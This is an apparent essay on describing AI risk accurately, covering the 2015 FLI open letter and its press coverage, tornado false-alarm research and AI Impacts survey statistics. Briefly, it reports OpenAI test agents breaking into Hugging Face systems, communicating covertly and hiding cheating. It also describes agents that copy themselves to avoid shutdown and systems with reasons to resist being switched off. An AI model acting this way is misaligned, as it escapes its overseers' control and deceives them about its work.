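# Communicating AI risk to policymakers and the public without alarmism

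## What counts as alarmism about AI

Researchers, companies and campaign groups have warned the public and governments about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, and critics have often called the warnings alarmist. The dangers range from fraud, which criminals already commit with AI tools, to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The evidence for these dangers differs greatly in kind and strength, so an accurate speaker has to discuss them with different degrees of confidence.

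Four concerns about AI come up most often. Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by cloning an executive's voice to trick a bank into making a transfer. A malfunction is when a system fails in legitimate use, such as when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) might copy itself onto outside computers and keep running after its makers try to stop it. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as when a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group. These categories overlap, since voice fraud is both misuse and a present harm, and other people draw the lines differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review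 that over 100 experts helped write, classes loss of control as a malfunction and adds a group of "systemic" risks such as lost jobs.

The evidence is firmest for fraud and cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which draws on incident records up to the end of August 2026, rates the evidence for both as strong and the number of incidents as rising fast. For dangers that depend on future AI systems, Bengio and colleagues had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents violated their instructions, used message boards to communicate covertly and hid their cheating, according to Breakthrough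 Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported in October. He may be right, but anyone who repeated the February statement that autumn should also have mentioned what had happened since.

Alarmism is warning that presents a danger as likelier, nearer, worse or more certain than the evidence supports. Complacency presents a danger as smaller or more remote than the evidence supports. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It remains hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds people back. On that evidence,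 it is alarmist to say that anyone can now make a plague with a chatbot, and complacent to say that nothing suggests chatbots help. An accurate statement is that the developers tested for the danger and could not rule it out.

Complacency about risk can arise without bad faith. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012), writing about climate research, describe restraint as a norm among scientists that leads many of them to understate their findings. A researcher who lowers an estimate out of caution still misinforms the audience, and people who act on the estimate may be harmed.

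### Accuracy, tone and effect

People use "alarmist" for several different complaints. Nerlich (2013) found that talk of alarmism in the climate debate began as soon as climate science became climate politics, around 1988. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, tried to get past the label by reviewing the evidence for each contested word ("catastrophic", "urgent", "irreversible"). He noted that all of these words are imprecise, but his method is sound because it checks whether an account is accurate and allows that an accurate account may be alarming.

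Much of the argument about AI alarmism is about motives. The columnist George Pitcher complains of "undue AI alarmism" in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026). His evidence is largely that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry says it will kill everyone, and that investment depends on the attention. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls extinction a story that the industry imposes. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The reply weakens the charge of hype, but neither side's point about motives settles how likely the harm is, because a warning can be true or false whatever the motive behind it.

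A warning's accuracy, tone and effect can differ, as public statements about cryptography showed on 2 December 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that discoveries by AI companies, alongside existing worries about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information. Technology companies then urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it," wrote the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he could not yet give all the details. The Straits Times' *'Do not ignore this'* called the statements ominous. In a second statement, the NSA and two other government offices said that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

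The two official statements are compatible, although the later one sounds like a retreat. "Significant" describes how bad the problem could become, while "immediate and widespread" is about when and where. Experts similarly said in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that nobody had shown current encryption was broken, but that organisations needed to replace it faster. The tone was frightening, but the full claim may well have been accurate. Outsiders could not check it while the details stayed secret. Its effect is separate from its accuracy and tone, and depends on whether organisations upgrade their systems, panic or ignore it. People may do nothing after hearing a true statement made calmly, or take a sensible precaution because of a false one.

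### When a warning is worth giving

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Anyone deciding whether to issue a warning faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and some arithmetic can help them decide.

Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it comes, r the share of that loss that heeding the warning prevents, and C the cost of warning, including any credibility the speaker loses. If the speaker stays silent, the expected loss is p × L. If the speaker warns, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus C. Warning is the better choice when it leaves the smaller total, which reduces to:

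p × r × L > C

Suppose a harm has a 2% probability (p) and would cause a loss of 10,000 (L). A warning would cut the expected loss by 25% (r) but would itself cause a loss of 30 (C), measured in the same units. The warning lowers the expected loss from the harm from 200 to 150, so the total with the warning's own loss included is 180. The warning is therefore worth giving, and would be at any probability above 1.2%. Yet the harm has a 98% chance of not occurring, and a speaker who gave ten such justified warnings about unrelated dangers would have about an 82% chance of seeing none come true.

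The fact that a predicted event did not happen does not by itself prove that the warning was alarmist, but it is some evidence about how likely the event was. If an audience is unsure whether the real probability was 2% or 90%, a non-event favours the lower figure by almost ten to one, because it had a 98% chance of happening in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. Years without the event are therefore strong evidence against a warning that gave a high probability, but hardly any evidence against one that gave a low probability.

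In an open letter published on 26 November 2026, the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic gave a 5 to 20% chance that AI would take over or badly disrupt ordinary life by the end of 2027, according to Webdunia's *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI'* (2026). By his own estimate, the disaster will probably not happen by then, so a normal start to 2028 would be very weak grounds for calling him an alarmist. That judgment depends more on whether his reasons supported the estimate when he wrote, which people can debate now.

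The rule is for deciding whether to warn, and it does not justify exaggerating the risk. A speaker who believes the risk is 2% but says 20% because 2% gets no headlines is an alarmist, even if they had good grounds for warning.

Critics can object that a large enough L would justify almost any warning, so anyone could justify one by describing a terrible enough outcome. If L is a trillion and r and C are unchanged, a probability of one in a billion is enough, because the left-hand side is 250 and the cost is only 30.

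I do not want to wave the objection away, so it is worth seeing how much it proves.

 

The rule is no help when probabilities are tiny. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of an unprecedented event from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet at one in a trillion the left-hand side drops to 0.25 and the rule gives the opposite answer. The other quantities also change with L. A warning of extinction that comes with no remedy has an r close to zero, and remedies on the scale of the danger, such as halting a whole line of technology, are expensive. It makes sense to apply the rule only where the probability is supported by evidence or by a chain of steps that others can inspect. Two long-standing critics of environmental doom made that demand in Breakthrough Journal. They doubt most estimates of AI catastrophe but accept that AI brings real risks, and they want people to examine "the actual pathways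 to catastrophic outcomes". Most prominent warnings about AI do not rely on such tiny probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten. With figures like these, the dispute is over whether the evidence supports p, and the size of L hardly matters.

### False alarms and credibility

A more practical objection is that C may grow over time, because each apparent false alarm may make the next warning less believable. A policy of warning at 2% would then defeat itself. Tornado warnings offer the most direct test, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn which were wrong. The measures that the US National Weather Service tracks include the probability of detection (the share of tornadoes it warned of) and the false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) (Trainor,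 2015). Forecasters who warn less readily raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 onwards across parts of the United States where different shares of warnings were false alarms. They found strong statistical evidence that a higher recent share of false alarms in an area increases both, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false before the deadly 2011 season, and a forecaster named Spann told the Monitor he had no doubt that the high share "killed people".

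*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among residents of the southeastern United States, neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and the false alarm ratio they perceived was unrelated to the actual one. Oddly, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take shelter.

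One study measures casualties and the other measures people's responses to warnings. Both rest on correlations, so other differences between places or people could explain part of either result. Repeated false alarms probably do some harm in some settings, but this evidence falls well short of showing that every failed warning ruins the next. It is also hard to generalize from tornadoes to AI, because a tornado warning comes from one official source and expires within the hour, while AI warnings come from rival speakers and may take years to resolve. An audience that lumps those speakers together will blame all of them for one person's exaggeration, which gives each of them too little reason to be careful.

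The year 2000 computer problem shows why it is hard to judge past warnings. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent huge sums on repairs, and 1 January 2000 brought few serious failures. Defenders of the warnings say the repairs worked. Sceptics point out that countries which did much less also had few serious failures, although some of those countries relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that suppliers had made elsewhere. An audience cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the warning succeeded (high r) or the danger was never large (low p).

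In the swine flu campaign of 1976, the response itself did harm. A new influenza strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, President Gerald Ford backed vaccination for the whole country, and more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign that December after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had been vaccinated. Harm of that kind belongs in C along with lost credibility. A warning can still be worth giving when the largest available response to it is not justified. The original concern in 1976 may have been reasonable, and some scientists had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have kept much of the protection with less harm.

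### Public warnings from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI could end the human race. An open letter on research priorities followed in January 2015. A call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems came in 2023, followed by the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2026, unions, religious groups and campaigners backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. On 13 October, around 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards, CNA reported. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the AI company Anthropic of racing to build what it warns about, and at least 80 researchers,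 executives and academics had signed it by 18 November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Jurkovic's letter appeared eight days later, and the encryption warning on 2 December.

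## The 2015 open letter and how it was reported

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small volunteer-run organisation that works to reduce existential risks, drafted the January 2015 letter and gathered signatures for it. It wanted AI researchers to take safety seriously, without frightening everyone else. The signatories included researchers who feared that superintelligence could end humanity and researchers who thought such fears were giving their field a bad name. Within two days, some news outlets were describing the letter as a plan to save mankind from machines.

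### The warnings of 2014

The best-known warnings of 2014 came from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who were famous but did not do AI research. Hawking and several other scientists published an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014), which tied the subject to a Hollywood film then in cinemas. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) recounts that Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that people needed to be "super careful with AI". ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* reports that in October 2014 he called AI the biggest existential threat and suggested some official oversight. He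 also told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that developing AI was like summoning a demon.

The most quoted warning came from Hawking, who said in a BBC interview that December that full AI could end the human race. The World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015) found this somewhat ironic, since he was welcoming smarter predictive software for his own speech at the time. The word "could" makes his claim hard to fault. But neither he nor Musk said how likely the outcome was or when it might happen, and people can easily drop the "could" when they repeat the claim.

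Some AI researchers resented this. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, complained to Inverse that Musk "uses literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field" while investing heavily in it. Etzioni did not object to people studying long-term risk, and he thought Bostrom's work had merit as long as people kept to rational terms and timescales.

### A conference without reporters

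The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought about 70 researchers to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The guests included Musk and Bostrom, who worried about superintelligence, and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who did not think it was much of a worry. The aim, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to identify research that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The organisers invited no press, promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, and did not announce the meeting until it was over.

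The organisers wanted people to speak candidly. A professor who privately takes extinction seriously, or who thinks the whole idea is silly, may hesitate to say so if the remark could appear in a newspaper the next morning. But the secrecy became a problem when the letter came out a week later. No reporter had heard the researchers disagree with each other, and the organisers would not release a complete guest list, though they later posted a list of participants and most of the talks on FLI's *AI conference* page (2015). A journalist in a hurry had the letter's text and alarming quotations from two of its signatories.

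### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the letter on Sunday, 11 January 2015. The letter's current page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is dated 28 October 2015, which has misled some later readers about when it appeared. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, posted the full text in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) on the same day the letter was published, when just over 70 people had signed.

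The letter has four paragraphs. The first describes what AI research had achieved by then, including speech recognition, image classification and machine translation. The second says that once a technique is commercially useful, small improvements are worth large sums, so companies invest more in research, which leads to more improvements. It calls the potential benefits "huge" and says that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". It adds only after this that it is important to research how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

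In the third paragraph, the signatories recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and explained in plain words what they meant: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." In the last paragraph, a single sentence, they called the research important and timely and added that people could start on it now.

The 2015 open letter contains no request for a pause, a law or a treaty, and no estimate of how likely any harm was or when it might come. The words "risk", "danger", "safety" and "superintelligence" do not appear in its four paragraphs.

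The letter was clearly not alarmist, since nobody can overstate a danger by calling it a potential pitfall. It is harder to say whether the letter was complacent. It accurately summarized what all the signatories agreed on, but it was a poor guide to what many of them believed. "Pitfall" is a mild word for human extinction, which Hawking had raised the month before and which FLI existed to prevent. Someone who read only the letter would not have learned that any signatory had extinction in mind.

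### The research priorities document

FLI attached a longer, more detailed document to the letter, titled *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, drafted it with Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI co-founder, and Daniel Dewey, an Oxford researcher. *Research priorities* begins with near-term problems, such as which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. It notes that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It also lists autonomous weapons, privacy and surveillance as research topics.

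They then divide the technical work into four areas, according to how a system might fail:

- **Verification** is proving that a system has the properties its designers specified. The authors' question for it is "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway ("Did I build the right system?"). Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose instructions are to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet them by dumping out its dirt and cleaning up the same dirt again and again.
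- **Security** is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** is keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?").

The second half of the paper covers the same four areas for much more capable future systems, where the problems become more serious. The section on control explains that a system choosing the best way to complete a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from finishing, including people switching it off, and proposes research on systems that would not resist. Superintelligence comes last. The paper quotes a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who reported "overall skepticism" about machines rapidly improving themselves but still thought more research would be valuable. It then quotes a Stanford project on the possibility that superintelligences could escape human control and "threaten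 humanity". This is the most frightening passage in either the letter or the paper, and the quotation continues immediately with the question of whether such outcomes are possible at all.

The document also argues for doing long-term research now. Some researchers hoped to build AI that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Estimates of their chances varied widely, but the document says few people would claim with great confidence that the chance was negligible. It cites Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. A non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in research, it argues, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

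The insurance argument is a good one, but it leaves out a step. It compares the chance that somebody builds such a system with the chance that a house burns down. To get a comparable figure, you have to multiply the first chance by the chance that the system does serious harm once it exists. Suppose two signatories both put the chance of human-level AI within some period at 20%. If one thinks such a system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1%. If the other thinks that chance is 0.01%, the overall risk is 0.002%, which is 500 times smaller. Both could accept the insurance argument as stated, because it doesn't include the probability they disagree about.

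### How opponents came to sign the same text

Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a significant existential risk and people such as Etzioni, who felt that one-sided media coverage of the risks was casting doubt on the field. The letter drew signatures from both groups. Etzioni signed, as did LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Bostrom signed too, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton also signed, eight years before his own public warnings.

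The letter gave each side something it wanted. Etzioni's side got a public statement that led with the benefits and praised the field's progress. Yudkowsky's side got leading AI researchers to endorse a programme that included his institute's topics, such as systems that do not resist being switched off. Neither side had to concede anything about how likely a catastrophe was, because people can support the letter's only recommendation for very different reasons. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has little reason to refuse to support the research if it is cheap and also useful for self-driving cars.

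The signatories did not agree on what the letter was for. In Emily Chung's CBC News story of 13 January, Selman, who had contributed to both documents, said he wanted AI researchers and developers to pay more attention to safety, and policymakers and the public to have something informative but not alarmist. Francesca Rossi, another signatory, told New Scientist that people should know AI researchers were thinking seriously about the concerns. Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI co-founder, wanted to show that the field was "a community of responsible people".

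It is hard to do all of this with one text. An AI researcher who has ignored safety needs to hear that there is a problem, while a newspaper reader who has just seen Hawking's warning may need to hear that the danger is uncertain and that capable people are working on it. The letter left the size of the problem open, which let signatories and journalists explain it in their own ways. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* remarked that people like Hawking and Musk urged caution but were "a bit less clear" about what to be cautious against, and presented other people's answers.

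### The headlines

Much of the coverage was reasonable. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had an accurate headline and presented loss of control as one of several research topics, alongside weapons and liability for driverless cars. The Guardian and The Independent used the word "research" in their headlines, though both also named Musk. Gizmodo's headline, *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, sounds more ominous, but Gizmodo reported in the text that the signatories were not calling for a ban.

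Other outlets changed the message. CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Statt wrote that this was decades away, but that experts were already preparing for "when -- not if" machines became smarter than people. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The letter contains no such pledge, and its authors had treated "if" as an open question. Further down, Statt did quote the letter's sentence about huge benefits and its request for research. IFLScience's picture caption described leading thinkers as acting "to prevent the creation of terminators".

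The BBC made a different mistake. Its headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, reversed the request, since the signatories wanted more research and did not offer to restrain any. The article itself was much closer to the letter. It mentioned speech recognition, driverless cars, disease and poverty, and described the pledge as one to make sure that AI research benefits mankind. It ended, under the subheading "Rampant AI", with Hawking's December interview, in which he said an AI might "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster.

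That ending is easier to defend than the headline. Hawking had signed the letter and sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, so his view of the danger was relevant, and the BBC said that he had given it in a separate interview. The BBC also correctly told readers that FLI tries to head off risks that could wipe out humanity, a fact that was not in the letter. But the story gave no other individual's view of the danger, so readers could easily have taken Hawking's for the view of all the signatories, including Etzioni and LeCun.

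### An attack on alarmism that also went wrong

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was the angriest response. It described the original letter as "a pretty bloodless affair", called the BBC's headline a falsehood, and accused journalists of lying to their readers. It noted that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped to write the letter or the research document. Both had instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of whom specialised in AI.

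Unlike the reporters he criticised, he had interviewed people involved. Krakovna was alarmed that the coverage dealt almost entirely with superintelligence. Selman said that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, and that "it's not that big of a worry for us". He was concerned about software that pursues a broad goal in unexpected ways, such as a mortgage company's program that digs too deep into an applicant's data and breaks privacy law. He thought research on superintelligence was a job for "a few people", and compared it to physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic disaster.

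By "us", Selman meant himself and probably many of his colleagues, but not everyone who had signed. For Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hawking it was a very big worry. The Popular Science writer nonetheless concluded that FLI wanted the field to explore the question without "any particular urgency", because he took the letter's calm tone as a sign of how its organisers felt.

Days later, the Popular Science writer corrected part of his article. Musk had pledged $10 million for FLI to distribute as research grants, and had said in a video that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. In an update, the writer admitted that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was. CNET had overstated how frightened the signatories were as a group, and Popular Science had understated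 how worried the organisers were. Both had to guess at the beliefs behind a mildly worded letter. The interviews with Selman and Krakovna were good reporting, but the message depended on who was interviewed, and a call to Yudkowsky would have produced a very different article.

Part of Selman's reassurance has also held up poorly. He told the magazine it was "much less clear" that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, because fundamental computational barriers might prevent it. By 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged that May, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It is debatable whether these results make the systems great mathematicians, but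 the barriers Selman had in mind have not prevented this progress.

His forecast was reasonable. He hedged it, and in the same interview he said the mainstream of the field expected machines to reach human level in some respects within 10 or 20 years. That expectation has held up well. Yet the article used his doubts to suggest that superintelligence was hardly worth considering, since a machine would have to program itself to become superintelligent. Calm experts can misjudge the future as easily as frightened ones, but readers rarely complain at the time because nobody has alarmed them.

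### What the careful wording achieved

The letter succeeded in getting researchers to agree, at least judging by its signatures. "Hundreds" had signed by 14 January, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). AI Magazine, a publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reprinted the text in its winter issue, where an editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put the count at nearly 7,000. FLI's page now shows 11,251 signatures, although text further down the page still gives "over 8,000".

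These totals are weak evidence of what experts thought, because anyone could sign. The editor's note lists filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals among the signatories. The first few dozen names are much stronger evidence, because they include the association's president and the heads of several leading laboratories. After the letter, it was much harder to dismiss AI safety as the hobby of a few philosophers and science-fiction readers.

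The agreement was limited. In September 2016 Etzioni attacked Bostrom, his fellow signatory, in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, and blamed Bostrom's book for headlines such as Newsweek's "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out". He surveyed AI researchers and argued that their answers refuted Bostrom's. The magazine then published a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which objected that Etzioni had not addressed the book's argument. The letter could not have settled this dispute because it left out the disputed question.

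Etzioni's complaint also shows how little the letter did to calm the press, since he was still objecting to the same kind of headline twenty months after signing a text that put the benefits first. In May 2015, Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) similarly complained that the media "relentlessly" focused on the concerns of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and pointed readers to a review of what prominent AI researchers thought. She was right about the coverage, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was partly responsible for it. Musk and Hawking were on its advisory board and had signed its letter, and their names were a large part of why newspapers wrote about it. FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) also promoted the coverage, telling supporters that outlets around the world, including the BBC and CNET, had featured the letter.

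This one case does not prove that the mild wording failed. A harsher letter might have produced even worse headlines, and without Hawking and Musk there might have been hardly any. But the wording clearly gave little protection against the errors that did occur, because the alarming material in the BBC and CNET stories did not come from the letter. A truthful sentence such as "We disagree about whether superintelligent AI is a serious danger, but we all think this research is worth doing" would have helped more. The research document has something close to it in the passages about sceptical panellists and widely varying estimates, but those are several pages in, and a reporter on a deadline was unlikely to reach them. Putting the disagreement in the letter might have lost a few signatures, but it would also have made it much harder to present either Hawking's fears or Selman's calm as everyone's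 view.

Leading with the benefits did not satisfy people who were already hostile, either. When AI Magazine printed the research document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) added a passage to the January version's conclusion. Critics had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", they wrote, and "we vigorously contest this characterization". That December, a think tank dismissed concerned researchers as Luddites. The Future of Life Institute replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* that the movement's goal was to ensure that AI research continued, not to slow it down.

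The letter was more useful to people who wanted to build on it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported on it within weeks, although only the attached document mentions weapons. In July 2015 FLI published a second letter, which called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) contrasted the July letter's "forceful tones" with the January letter's talk of great potential. Some readers confused the two letters. eTeknix named and quoted the January letter but described it as an appeal to the military by more than 1,000 experts, which roughly matches the July letter's subject and number of signatories. In January 2017 many of the same people met again at Asilomar in California, for what CSER (2017) called a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference.

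FLI later gave up the mild approach. In the spring of 2023, *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (Brustein, 2023) described the tone of the 2015 documents as "predominantly upbeat" and compared them with the institute's new letter, which asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. It has more than 134,000 signatures, about twelve times as many as the 2015 letter.

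## Stating how likely a harm is and how sure experts are

People with opposite views could sign the 2015 open letter because nobody asked them how likely a catastrophe was. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers that question in four surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the largest, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences.

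One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who saw this wording was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

### Median and mean

The median is the middle answer when you put all the answers in order. The mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose ten researchers give these percentages (the numbers are invented):

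1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 159, so the mean is 15.9%. The two most worried researchers account for 110 of the 159 points. If the researcher who said 60 had said 90, the mean would have risen to 18.9%, but the median would have stayed at 5%.

A reporter with these ten answers could truthfully write that the typical researcher says 5%, that researchers say 16% on average, or that 40% of them say at least 10%, though these sound like results from three different surveys.

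The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, because a few extreme or careless answers hardly move it. Presenting the mean as what "most researchers think" is alarmist. But the mean is the right probability to use for a decision if you think each of the ten researchers is equally likely to be right. Expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, so the answers of 50% and 60% should count in full, and quoting only the median can understate the risk.

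It is easy to confuse how likely experts think a harm is with how sure they are. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave 5% as the mean prediction, which is about a third of the real mean. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. A headline such as "researchers think there is a 5% chance" therefore gives the false impression that researchers share an estimate.

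### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts wrote three versions of the extinction question and assigned respondents to them at random. These are the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
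| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

People asked about extinction from losing control of AI (second row) gave higher answers. This is odd because losing control is only one of several ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The choice of wording can double the median, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

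Answers about timing are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and her co-authors asked half the respondents to name the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and asked the other half for the probability by a given year. The forecast for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The combined forecast was 2047 for that milestone but 2116 for automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning such answers into a single curve requires judgement about how to fit each person's answers and how to combine them.

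The most extreme wording effect comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses. They showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording, which suggests that some people who write "5%" only mean "small". Grace, who wrote the FAQ, replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. Both replies are reasonable, but she also says that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

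The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so whichever average is used, nobody can tell from the answers how likely researchers think it is that everyone dies. Grace suspects that literal extinction is a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes. The difference matters to readers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction, and that anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

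### Who answered

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

As precautions, AI Impacts described the subject in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best check comes from people with little interest in the subject. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

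This is good evidence that the result isn't due to enthusiasts, but it doesn't rule out every bias, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said. The accurate phrase is therefore "half of the researchers who responded", since "half of AI researchers" would be a guess.

### The claim that half of AI researchers gave a 10% chance of extinction

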